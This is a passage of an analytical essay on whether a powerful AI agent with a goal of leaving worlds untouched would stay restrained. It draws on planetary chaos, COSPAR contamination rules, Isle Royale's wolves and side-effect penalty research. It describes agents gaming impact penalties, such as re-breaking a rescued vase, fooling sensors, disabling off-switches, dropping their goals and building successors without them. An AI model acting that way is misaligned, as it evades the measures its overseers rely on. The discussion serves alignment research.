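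The replies are also weaker against this version. An agent's visit changes a civilization's history even if the whole civilization expects to gain from it. Changing who is born there is a large interference, whether or not it harms anyone. An agent whose goal forbids interference absolutely can't justify interfering by the good it will do over the next million years. Only an agent-neutral goal allows a similar trade, as with the guard posts in the earlier example.

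A goal this strict stops restraining the agent once the agent has broken it. Suppose the agent wants a planet's history to be exactly what it would have been without the agent, and counts any difference as complete failure. It would be paralysed until its first careless act changed that history, and after that nothing it did could make things any worse by its own standard. To keep restraining itself, it would need a measure of interference that comes in degrees.

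### Lifeless worlds and sub-millimetre differences

The motion of lifeless planets can also be very sensitive to small changes. In 2009 the astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickael Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years of the Solar System. According to *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (Zeebe 2015), neighbouring simulations differed at the start by only 0.38 millimetres in Mercury's semi-major axis, a measure of its orbit's size. Across the whole set, the difference was 0.95 metres, less than the uncertainty in astronomers' measurements.

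In most of Laskar and Gastineau's simulations of the Solar System, the planets carried on much as they do now, but in about 1%, Mercury's orbit became far more elongated. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* describes one run in which Mercury hits Venus in 1.76 billion years, three in which it falls into the Sun, and another in which Mars passes within 800 kilometres of the Earth in about 3.34 billion years. *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), an account from the researchers' institute, IMCCE at Paris Observatory, reports 201 versions of what could happen after that close approach. Mars left the Solar System in five, and in the rest there was a collision within 100 million years. Mars hit the Earth in 29 and Venus hit the Earth in 18.

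According to Zeebe, such differences grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every five million years. At that rate, a difference of one millimetre becomes about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 163 million years. An agent therefore gains little by being gentle, because the effect of nudging a planet a billion times less takes only about 104 million years longer to reach the same size. Even the recoil from launching a spacecraft would eventually have a large effect.

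Zeebe also found that the odds of disaster depend on the method of calculation. He started some simulations from a possible future in which Mercury's orbit was already very elongated. The chance that it would become even more elongated within 500 million years was over 90% with one set of coordinates and 40–55% with another. The choice of coordinates can't affect real planets, so the 1% figure is uncertain, though the sensitivity to small differences is much better established.

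MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos a "red herring" in the debate about harm, because systems that are not chaotic can also be sensitive to how they start, and chaotic systems are often disordered in detail but orderly on a large scale. They are right that the argument about harm doesn't depend on chaos, since births are enough to support it. But lifeless worlds have no births, so an argument that every act disturbs them does depend on chaos or something like it.

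Their point about large-scale order suggests a better goal for a preserver. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) reports on 1,600 simulations, with Mercury starting 1.75 millimetres further out in each than in the last. The size, shape and tilt of the Earth's orbit stayed within narrow bands in every one. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (Laskar, 2012) explains that the motion of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune is even more regular. A spacecraft launch will therefore change where the Earth is on its orbit in 300 million years, but very probably not what kind of orbit it has. An agent that wanted every planet to keep its exact future position could do nothing, but one that cared only about the general character of a planetary system could do a good deal if it accepted a small chance of ruining Mercury, and perhaps an equal chance of saving it.

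### Counting fewer effects

An agent could also escape paralysis by counting only the effects it intends. Someone who drives to buy milk, for example, doesn't intend any fatal crash that the trip might lead to over the next century. In *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, Chappell (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting this reply to MacAskill and Mogensen. It relies on the Doctrine of Double Effect, which holds that harm you intend, as a goal or a means, is harder to justify than harm you only foresee.

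The reply prevents paralysis, but Chappell notes that it gives up constraints that many people want to keep. For example, the driver on the way to the beach doesn't intend to kill the walker, who is only in the way. Chappell suspects that people object more strongly to this death than to distant ones simply because they can picture the victim. If so, there may be no principled basis for treating the deaths differently. Howard Nye had already questioned this use of double effect in "Chaos and Constraints" (2014) by comparing small intended harms with much larger side effects.

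A rule against interference that counted only intended effects would restrain expansion more than one might expect. It would forbid an agent from mining a protected asteroid, because the agent would be using the asteroid as a means. But it would let the agent blow up an unprotected asteroid next to an inhabited planet, knowing that the fragments would hit the planet, because the damage would be neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. A sensible version of the goal would also have to limit side effects.

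Counting only foreseeable effects looks more promising. James Lenman argued in 2000 that effects which even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee ordinarily have no bearing on whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" means. If you have to know that the effect will follow, you may play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, because you don't know the gun will fire. If the effect only has to be probable enough, there must be a cut-off probability. They imagine a button that gives you a small benefit and has a chance just below the cut-off of killing someone. Before pressing it, you learn that it would kill a million people instead of one. Surely you should think again, but under the rule the risk still doesn't count.

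This is a strong objection to any single cut-off that ignores how bad the result would be. But if the cut-off falls as the stakes rise, the agent is weighing probability against severity, which is how MacAskill and Mogensen derived paralysis.

Foreseeability is also an awkward standard for a very intelligent agent. The better it predicts, the more effects it has to count, and it could avoid counting some of them by choosing not to investigate. It can also foresee an effect without knowing the details. For example, it can be nearly certain that its visit will prevent some children from being born without knowing which ones.

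Small effects grow, so an agent that limits the size of its effects has to decide when to measure them. At the rate Zeebe gives, a difference of one millimetre between two orbits grows by only about 0.02% in 1,000 years. An agent that ignored everything after the first 1,000 years could launch spacecraft without making any measurable difference to the planets, but it would also be indifferent to a collision that it caused in the year 200 million.

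A time limit helps much less with inhabited planets, where one altered birth can lead to many more within a few generations. There the agent would have to ignore which individuals exist and look only at broad features of a society, such as its technology, languages and form of government. Starfleet's crews understand the Prime Directive in roughly this way. They worry about giving a planet advanced weapons, but not about whether a disguised officer's small disruptions will change which children are born.

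### A threshold in practice: planetary protection

Space agencies already use thresholds of this kind to keep Earth microbes off other worlds. The international Committee on Space Research, COSPAR (2026), maintains a voluntary policy to help states comply with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires them to avoid harmful contamination. The latest version, which COSPAR approved in November 2025, sorts missions into five categories.

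| Category | Missions | Examples of destinations |
|---|---|---|
| I | All missions to places of no direct interest for understanding the origin of life | Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io, some asteroids |
| II | All missions to places of interest where the chance of spoiling later research is remote | Venus, the Moon, comets, Jupiter |
| III | Flybys and orbiters where that chance is significant | Mars, icy worlds |
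| IV | Landers and probes where that chance is significant | Mars, icy worlds |
| V | Missions that bring samples back, in addition to their outbound category | Anywhere, with strict containment for samples from Mars |

A Mars lander may carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores, with no more than 300,000 on its surfaces and an average of no more than 300 per square metre. COSPAR uses "spores" for microbes that survive 15 minutes at 80°C and then grow in a laboratory dish. If the lander is to look for living organisms, either the whole lander or the parts that handle samples must meet a limit of 30 spores.

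For icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa, COSPAR requires a mission team to show that the chance of introducing a living organism from Earth into any place warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. No known organism from Earth can reproduce below that temperature. The 1,000 years run from the start of this century, whereas the corresponding period for Mars is 50 years from launch.

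The time limit matters because microbes that start to multiply after it has passed do not count. Scientists calculated that material from a spacecraft crash on Ganymede, another of Jupiter's moons, would take at least 7,000 years to sink to ice warm enough for microbes to multiply. The calculation supported a Category II rating for JUICE, a European mission to Ganymede.

COSPAR can accept this because its policy exists to protect research into the origin of life and to protect the Earth from anything brought back from space. Neither aim requires Europa to remain untouched for its own sake. The policy also lets an expanding agent use most of what it would want. For some asteroids, it requires little beyond paperwork and a check on the spacecraft's trajectory, so the agent could comply and still destroy them.

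Still, the policy shows that an agent can follow a non-interference rule if the rule specifies what counts as a disturbance, where, for how long and with what probability. A preserver could adopt a stricter rule of the same kind, such as one that forbids taking material from any planet and allows at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accidental impact over a million years.

COSPAR's limit for icy worlds applies to each mission separately, but the agent would have to limit the combined risk from everything it does. If 10,000 missions to Europa each carried a 1-in-10,000 risk, the chance that at least one contaminated it would be about 63%. Space agencies send too few missions for this to matter much, but a powerful agent could send millions. If the total risk for Europa had to stay below 1 in 10,000, each of a million missions could carry a risk of only about 1 in 10 billion. A combined limit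 that covered a million planets together would also deal with much of the button problem, since an act that endangered all of them would use up far more of the allowance than an act that endangered one.

### The agent that switches itself off

An agent that doesn't accept any of these limits might conclude that it should stop existing. MacAskill and Mogensen compare their conclusion to *sallekhana*, an ideal death in Jain ethics, in which a person sits motionless until they starve to avoid harming any living thing. They also consider a person who seals himself off from the world in a bomb shelter in Utah, where he can be as busy as he likes. But buying the shelter, travelling there and stocking it all affect other people.

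A machine that presses its own off switch can also interfere. If people depend on it, its sudden disappearance will alter their day much more than a slow car would, and so will probably change which children they have. A machine that wanted never to interfere, starting now, would therefore not press the switch. It would do nothing until its power ran out, and it would not resist if somebody else turned it off. A machine that wanted to minimize its interference over its whole history would have a better reason to press the switch, because one last disturbance would replace all its later ones.

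Doing nothing may not be innocent either. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, and if you lie still, you kill her by suffocation. A machine could easily be in this position. If it has probes on course for an inhabited planet and switches itself off, the probes will still arrive. To avoid interfering, it would have to turn them round before switching off, and a machine that had already spread through a galaxy might need a very long time to withdraw.

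Bennett's general theory would cause even more trouble. On his account, you make something happen, rather than merely allow it, if explaining it requires a fact about you that excludes most of the ways you could have moved. Keeping still excludes almost all of them, so you make happen anything that depends on your keeping still. If the whole future of a planet depends on exactly what the agent does, the agent would interfere as much by staying still as by acting. It couldn't achieve its goal, and the goal would give it no reason to prefer doing nothing.

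MacAskill and Mogensen have two answers. First, the exact course of history may depend on your staying still even though no single event in it does, because each event might also have happened after most of the movements you could have made instead. Second, Bennett's theory seems wrong in at least one case. Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room. Dust settles, closes an electric circuit and sets off a bomb that kills Bill. If Henry had moved, Bill would have lived, but it sounds odd to say that Henry killed him. MacAskill and Mogensen are not completely confident that their argument supports staying still, but they expect any alternative to be nearly as unattractive.

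An agent-neutral preserver has much less reason to switch itself off, since it could then no longer protect the stars from whoever comes next. Whoever found its hardware could also restart it with a different goal.

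## Leaving things alone, or keeping them as they are

Keeping a place "untouched" can mean that nothing outside it influences it, or that it stays as it is. These goals conflict wherever a place changes by itself, and wilderness managers have long had to choose between them. Stars, for example, will burn out even if an agent that wants to preserve them switches itself off, which matters only if its goal is to keep them as they are.

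### The wolves of Isle Royale

Isle Royale is a remote island national park in Lake Superior, and Congress has designated about 99% of it as wilderness. According to the National Park Service's *Record of Decision* (2018), wolves probably first arrived between 1948 and 1950 by crossing about 24 kilometres of ice. They became the only predators of the island's moose. Their numbers peaked at 50 in 1980, but by 2018 only two were left.

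The National Park Service's *Why Relocate Wolves to Isle Royale?* gives several causes for the wolves' decline. A dog virus reached the island around 1980, though nobody is certain how. As the climate warmed, ice bridges formed less often, and as a result few new wolves arrived. A single male came in 1997, and by 2008 more than half of the wolves were his descendants. Then three wolves fell into a flooded nineteenth-century mine shaft. One was a young female, and females were already scarce. The last two wolves were father and daughter, and also half-siblings. The moose were increasing by about 22% a year, fast enough to double in three and a half years.

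The Park Service considered four options:

- do nothing, and let wolves come and go by themselves;
- bring in 20 to 30 wolves over three years, and none after five;
- bring in 6 to 15, and add more as needed for at least 20 years;
- wait, and act only if the evidence showed that the island needed a predator.

The last option resembles the position the wolf biologist David Mech defended in *The case for watchful waiting with Isle Royale's wolf population* (2013). In June 2018 the Park Service decided to bring in 20 to 30 wolves. It reasoned that this would restore the island's "natural quality" while limiting "long-term trammeling" (continued human manipulation). It therefore treated naturalness and freedom from management as separate goods, and gave up some of the second to get more of the first.

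The ecologists who ran the island's long study of wolves and moose had argued for intervening. John Vucetich, Rolf Peterson and Michael Nelson held that leaving nature alone is not necessarily best once humans have altered its course, as Michigan Tech reported in *What Should Be Done About the Disappearing Wolves of Isle Royale?* (2012). In *The Importance of Restoring Wolf Predation on Isle Royale* (2016), Vucetich and Peterson wrote that humans were "unquestionably" involved in the wolves' decline. On this view, flying wolves in makes up for the ice bridges lost to a warmer climate.

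In *Wolves and Isle Royale*, Kevin Proescholdt, writing for the conservation group Wilderness Watch, argued against bringing new wolves to the island. He held that wilderness is a place where people don't intervene, even if the wolves die out. He also feared that one intervention would lead to others. The new wolves would become inbred too, and if the climate killed the moose, managers might have to import moose to feed the wolves. The same reasoning could justify bringing back caribou and lynx, which had lived on the island long before wolves or moose.

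The point about caribou counts strongly against anyone who wants the island to stay as it was, because they have to choose a date. Isle Royale became a national park before the wolves came, so restoring it to its condition at that time would mean removing them. In 1963 a committee led by the zoologist A. Starker Leopold in effect chose a date when it advised managers to restore parks to roughly the condition in which the first European visitors found them. Howard Zahniser, the main author of the Wilderness Act, wanted people to be "guardians, not gardeners". Sierra Club's *Is Bringing New Wolves to Isle Royale National Park "Restocking the Zoo"?* recounts that he called Leopold's approach "a serious threat" to the idea of wilderness.

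When a reader objected that humans had already changed the island's climate, Wilderness Watch replied that such unintended changes are regrettable, but that the law seeks to prevent deliberate ones. This position is consistent, but it means accepting whatever the unintended changes lead to.

The Park Service moved 19 wolves to Isle Royale in 2018 and 2019. By early 2026 there were 37, according to Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026). The number of moose had fallen from about 2,000 in 2019 to 524, and for the first time in 68 years the winter survey team saw no calves. Young balsam firs, which moose eat in winter, grew 2.7 centimetres in a year, compared with about 20 in years when moose eat little of them. CBS News' *Isle Royale wolves inbred but likely to survive, study shows* (October 2026) reports that inbreeding and isolation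 still threaten the new population.

The intervention restored predation. But the Park Service had also expected wolves to reduce the swings in moose numbers, and a fall of about three quarters in seven years is a large swing. This doesn't show that leaving the island alone would have been better, because even more moose might have starved. Nobody can observe what the island would have been like without the new wolves, let alone without any human influence.

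### A penalty for changing the world

AI researchers faced a similar choice when designing agents to do a task without damaging their surroundings. A robot that carries a box across a room should not knock over a vase on the way, but its designers can't list everything it should avoid breaking. In the late 2010s, several groups proposed a general penalty for changing the world.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided such a penalty into two parts. One is the baseline, which is the state of the world that the agent compares with the actual one. The other is a measure of how far the two differ. At each step the agent receives

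r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task when the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation from it, and β sets how heavily deviation counts. They compared three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done everything it did except its latest action.

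Suppose an agent starts work at eleven, moves a chair at noon and waters a plant at one. Just after one, the starting-state baseline has the chair in its old place and the clock at eleven. The inaction baseline also has the chair in its old place, but the clock at one. The stepwise baseline has the clock at one and the chair in its new place, but the plant unwatered.

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But one irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. An absolute ban on altering a planet's history had the same fault. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed "relative reachability", which measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages this over all states. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach,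 so the penalty keeps rising.

They tested these combinations in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares in which an agent learns by trial and error. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the world can't return to its starting state once someone eats the dish. With either of the other baselines, the agent left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

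In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty were one point a step and 17 steps remained, putting the vase back would avoid most of the 17-point penalty, and the agent would keep its 50 points. A version that penalized only irreversible losses did not do this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase off the belt, because that baseline penalized the rescue only once.

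Stepwise inaction avoided both kinds of bad behaviour, but it requires the agent to forecast what will follow from each act. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt, for example, does no visible damage at that step. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

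Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured deviation differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes any act that changes how well it could pursue them. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* afterwards and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals were random, yet the full method passed all five of their tests, which included not pushing a crate into a corner and not disabling an off-switch. Changing the baseline brought the bad behaviour back. With the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a person, and with inaction it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

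These experiments are good evidence that the choice of baseline can produce such behaviour, since almost nothing else differed between the agents. They are much weaker evidence that any baseline would work outside a gridworld, because Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and no agent has such a model of Isle Royale.

Later work has only partly closed this gap. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes these measures as limited to simple settings, because the agent must observe the whole state of its world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline, for much the same reasons as earlier researchers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner's method to other ways of scoring an act. It also adjusts the penalty's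 weight as the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

For agents built on language models, researchers can also judge actions by what the user permitted, without using a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found violations, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. Permission is a sensible standard for an office assistant, but no one is in a position to permit changes to an uninhabited galaxy.

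Another limitation of attainable utility preservation as a model for preservers is that it protects the agent's own future options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. The method might still discourage expansion, because it penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, and a probe that gave the agent a galaxy would greatly increase that ability for nearly any goal. But the agent would incur almost no penalty for grinding up an asteroid it had no use for.

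### Stars, asteroids and sterile worlds

The table applies the three baselines to cases on a cosmic scale, which these researchers did not consider. It assumes that the agent wants only to keep the world as close as possible to its baseline, and that any change the agent has already made was accidental or served some earlier purpose.

| Case | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
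| Stars are burning out | Slow the burning as far as possible | Let them burn out | Let them burn out |
| An asteroid is about to hit a living planet | Deflect it | Let it hit | Let it hit |
| The agent has already deflected such an asteroid | Keep the planet safe | Put the asteroid back on course, or do the same damage another way | Leave things as they now are |
| Life may arise on a sterile world | Prevent it | Let it arise | Let it arise |
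| The agent has brought microbes to a sterile world | Remove them | Remove them | Leave them there |

An agent with the starting-state baseline would have a huge amount of change to prevent. The Sun alone turns about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen into helium every second, and the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars. Lighter stars burn their fuel more slowly, so the agent might remove gas from heavy stars and store it. This would change the stars too, but perhaps less than letting them burn out. The agent would also have to divert asteroids, hold planets in their orbits and watch for new life wherever it might arise. It would always have more to do and could never fully succeed, because no machinery can stop usable energy from running down.

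Such an agent would also have reason to act quickly, since every year of delay means more change that it can't reverse. If using up a few star systems would slow the burning of the rest, it would have a stronger reason to do so than the agent that built guard posts, because the stars are certain to burn out, while a rival might never come. A goal of no change is in effect the agent-neutral goal of the earlier sections, extended to changes that nobody causes. It therefore gives the agent a reason to expand almost everywhere, even in a universe with no rivals.

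The inaction baseline forbids all of this, but it would also give an agent that once saved a living planet a reason to destroy it, just as the gridworld agent put back the vase. Under the same baseline, the agent would clean up its own contamination, which most people would welcome. Whether undoing an effect is good seems to depend on whether the effect was good, and a pure non-interference goal ignores that.

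Stepwise inaction never gives an agent a reason to destroy what it has saved, and it comes closest to the strict constraint described earlier, which counts only what the agent does now. But it also gives the agent no reason to repair its mistakes. If a probe crashes and spreads microbes across a moon, the next baseline includes the contaminated moon, so leaving it that way carries no penalty. An agent that travelled widely and had many accidents could leave the galaxy very different from how it found it.

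Most of the philosophers who defend wild nature would reject the starting-state baseline. Elliot values a forest partly for its origin, and a star that engineers kept shining would have the wrong kind of history. Rolston finds value in nature's creative power, which an agent would stop if it prevented all change. His rule against blowing up Jupiter's Great Red Spot doesn't require anyone to keep the storm going if it fades. Still, people often try to stop change in things they value, such as the decay of paintings and the extinction of species, even where the causes are natural. An agent that learned preservation from museums might intervene much more than one that learned it from Zahniser.

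### Do humans count as nature?

The goal of no outside influence is clear only if it is clear what counts as outside. Nobody says the first wolves interfered with Isle Royale by walking across the ice. If humans are as much a part of nature as wolves, colonists travelling to another star are doing the same thing on a larger scale, and an agent that stopped them would be the one interfering. If humans are outside nature, the colonists are like the people who flew in the new wolves, and an agent that wanted no outside influence would have a reason to turn them back.

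Biology doesn't settle whether human actions count as natural. Although humans evolved, as wolves did, that doesn't make arson a natural event like lightning. An agent could coherently count human actions as natural or as interference. But it has to treat at least its own actions as interference, because otherwise its mining would count as natural and its goal would forbid nothing. The two inaction baselines separate out the agent's actions without a theory of nature, because they compare the world with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

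Those baselines include whatever humans do without the agent's help, such as the person eating the sushi. So an agent with a stepwise baseline would not try to stop or slow humanity's spread through the galaxy, even to protect the stars. But it would refuse to build the ships, so people would have to manage without its help.

An agent with the starting-state baseline would have a reason to stop human expansion, as it would any other process, and to confine humanity to the territory people held when the agent was switched on. It would perhaps also have a reason to prevent births, deaths and new ideas there. An agent-neutral preserver that doesn't count humans as part of nature would be less extreme, because it would let stars burn out and life arise. But it would also stop people from expanding if it gave no independent weight to their wish to do so.

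Humans also built the agent, which makes it hard to say what would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues mention a version of the inaction baseline, from Armstrong and Levinstein, in which the AI was never switched on. If the designers would then have switched on a different machine, the baseline has to include whatever that machine would have done. If it would have turned the galaxy into paperclips, an intact galaxy is an enormous deviation from the baseline, and the agent would reduce the deviation by making the paperclips itself. To avoid this, the goal would have to exclude the agent's possible replacements from the baseline, even though they are as much a part of what would have happened as the missing ice bridges are on Isle Royale.

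The stepwise baseline avoids the problem of replacements because it depends only on what happens next, but it becomes dangerous once people depend on the agent. If the agent runs the air supply of a colony on Mars, doing nothing would be disastrous, as with the car on the winding road, because the colonists would suffocate. The agent would incur no penalty for letting them die, and would even count keeping the air on as interference. The colonists would be safer if the baseline were that the agent continued its normal duties. But somebody would have to decide which duties were normal, and if one of them was building ships for colonists, the goal would no longer restrain expansion.

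## Would an agent keep such a goal as it changes itself and its picture of the world?

A powerful agent could probably rewrite its own program, build machines more capable than itself and learn physics that nobody knows today. A goal of leaving the stars alone will restrain it for long only if the goal survives these changes. Whether a goal survives is a separate question from whether it is good, since an agent built to make paperclips might keep that goal for a billion years. Moral argument might persuade an agent to give up a goal, but an agent can also lose one without hearing any argument against it.

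### Why agents might protect their goals

Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to act on them in the future if it still has them. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a stronger version, in which an agent that cares only about maximizing one utility function never chooses an act that it predicts will alter that function. For example, an agent that wants the Moon left untouched would refuse a software update that made it indifferent to the Moon, because it would expect to start mining there after the update.

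Bostrom thinks goals may matter more to a software agent than its own survival. Such an agent can copy itself, so it loses little if one copy stops running while another with the same goals continues.

He also lists reasons an agent might have to change its final goals:

- It may want others to trust it. It could adopt a final goal of keeping its commitments and let others verify the change, which would help a preserver that hoped to divide the stars with a rival by treaty.
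- Others may care what its goals are. Settlers might pay a preserver to become less strict, or threaten it.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function may take up more memory than it is worth.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that the general argument guarantees much. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is only biased towards preserving them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its final goals taken together. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it also applies to keeping a goal.

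An agent that values both untouched worlds and scientific knowledge could delete the first value and then mine the worlds to build laboratories. If, by its present values, spoiling the worlds is a loss of 10 units and the knowledge is a gain of 3, it will keep the first value. If the loss were only 2 units, it would have no objection to the deletion, but it would also have mined the worlds without it. So an agent that judges the future by its present values usually has reason to protect a preservation goal that is strong enough to restrain it.

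### The timing problem

That argument takes for granted that the agent judges the future by its present values. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental reason requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis concerns only means. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

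1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has.
2. While the agent has the goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it by dropping it.
3. After the agent drops the goal, any failure concerns a goal that it no longer has.
4. So there is no time at which dropping the goal makes the agent means-irrational.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night, so when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she has no goal of eating it and declines. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan says he claims only that giving up a goal isn't irrational. He doesn't predict that agents will drop their goals, and he accepts that keeping a goal is usually rational because it makes success more likely.

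A critic there answers by simplifying another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps the goal.

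Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that an agent normally may not ensure that it will lack the means it needs later, but they make an exception when the means is having the goal, since the agent never fails at a goal while it has it. The critic replies that an agent is means-irrational if it neglects a necessary means, whether or not it reaches the goal. That seems right about Marian, because she wants the wall to be blue, and the wall's colour doesn't depend on what she wants on the second day.

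But some agents may not want things the way Marian does. Other commenters suggested that the dispute depends on how an agent scores the future. Suppose an agent loses a point for every protected asteroid it disturbs. It could edit itself today into a miner that would disturb 100 of them tomorrow and gain a point for each.

| How the agent scores tomorrow | Keep the goal | Become a miner |
|---|---|---|
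| By today's goal | 0 | −100 |
| By whatever goal it has tomorrow | 0 | +100 |
| By today's goal, but only if it still has that goal | 0 | 0 |

An agent that judges the edit by its current goal will refuse it. An agent that judges by the goal it would have afterwards will accept it, though one commenter points out that it would do even better to give itself the easiest goal it could find. Southan says that his argument assumes neither of these. He suggests that an agent might evaluate the future with its current goal but regard failure as irrelevant once it no longer has that goal (the last row). That agent is indifferent to the edit, so any small advantage of the edit would be enough for it to accept.

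Southan says he is attacking only the claim that any rational agent, however alien, must protect its goals. He allows that particular agents may do so for other reasons. Even if his critics are right about Marian, we can't infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it will keep a preservation goal. We also have to know how it values the time after it loses the goal.

### Building a successor without the goal

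Whether an agent keeps a non-interference goal can depend on how the goal is worded. A present-only agent wants, at each moment, not to interfere at that moment. A lifelong agent wants never to interfere. The two behave alike most of the time, but only the lifelong agent has a reason to care what it will do next year.

Suppose each agent could use material from an unprotected asteroid to build a much more capable successor that lacked the goal. The successor would answer some scientific questions that the agent cares about a little, but there is a 30% chance (a made-up figure) that it would consume 1,000 protected star systems.

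The present-only agent builds the successor, because doing so disturbs no protected system today and what the successor does later is not the agent's present interference. The agent would be just as indifferent to what its own later self does, so its goal would give it no reason to repair a fault that was going to erase that goal overnight.

One could tighten the goal to count the foreseeable effects of each act as part of the act. Building the successor would then be an expected disturbance of 300 systems, and the agent would refuse. But the agent still wouldn't repair the fault, because leaving a fault alone is not an act. So an agent with a goal like this can refuse to discard the goal and still let it decay.

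The lifelong agent would repair the fault. Whether it would build the successor depends on whether the successor's conduct counts as its own. Bostrom suggests that it may sometimes be better to tell software agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. That test would defeat the goal's purpose here, because a successor without the goal would count as a different agent, and the original could release it without violating the goal. To prevent this, the goal has to cover whatever the agent's creations do, and whatever their creations do, even if they share none of its values.

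With that wording, the lifelong agent has a strong reason to restrict its successors. Suppose careful inspection leaves a 1% chance that a successor lacks the goal. The expected loss falls from 300 systems to 3, which an agent with a weighted goal might accept. But if successors build their own successors, and each generation has a 1% chance of losing the goal, the chance that it disappears somewhere in 100 generations is about 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, the agent would have to reduce the chance per generation to about 1 in 10,000. It might allow only a few generations, or forbid its successors to design others. It might even stop improving itself, although Bostrom expects nearly every agent to want better thinking as a means to its goals.

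If the goal protects how other minds develop, it may also protect the agent's successors, since they may be minds too. An agent that keeps correcting its successors' values would then be interfering with them. It could argue that choosing a mind's values before it exists isn't interference, because the mind hasn't begun to develop. Correcting those values afterwards is harder to justify, so the agent would have to get the design right the first time.

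Even a far-sighted agent might delete a rule that it expects never to need. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. It plans to gather materials first and then make the paperclips. If killing people wouldn't help it make more paperclips in the second step, it can drop the ban on killing during the first step and still do as well as possible. Similarly, an agent confined to one solar system might delete a rule about other stars and later discover how to reach them.

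Bostrom's point about memory could give the agent a weak motive for deleting the rule. But the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching them all puts at least 100,000 stars at stake in expectation. Protecting them is surely worth the little memory the rule takes up. The greater danger is an agent that assigns zero probability to interstellar travel.

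### When the agent's concepts no longer fit

An agent can also keep the wording of its goal but change its picture of the world so much that the words no longer describe anything in it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. In his example, an agent that models the world using classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it no longer knows how to judge whether a state of the world meets its goal.

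Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. For example, an agent meant to preserve the Moon could satisfy such a goal by holding a photograph of the Moon in front of its camera while it dug up the real one.

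His own method translates the goal using a function that maps each state in the new model to a state in the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. The agent then values a new state according to the old states it corresponds to. To find this function, a program searches for a pair of mappings between the models, one in each direction, that make the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and about sensor readings match as closely as possible. The search uses only the structure of the models and ignores the labels on the states.

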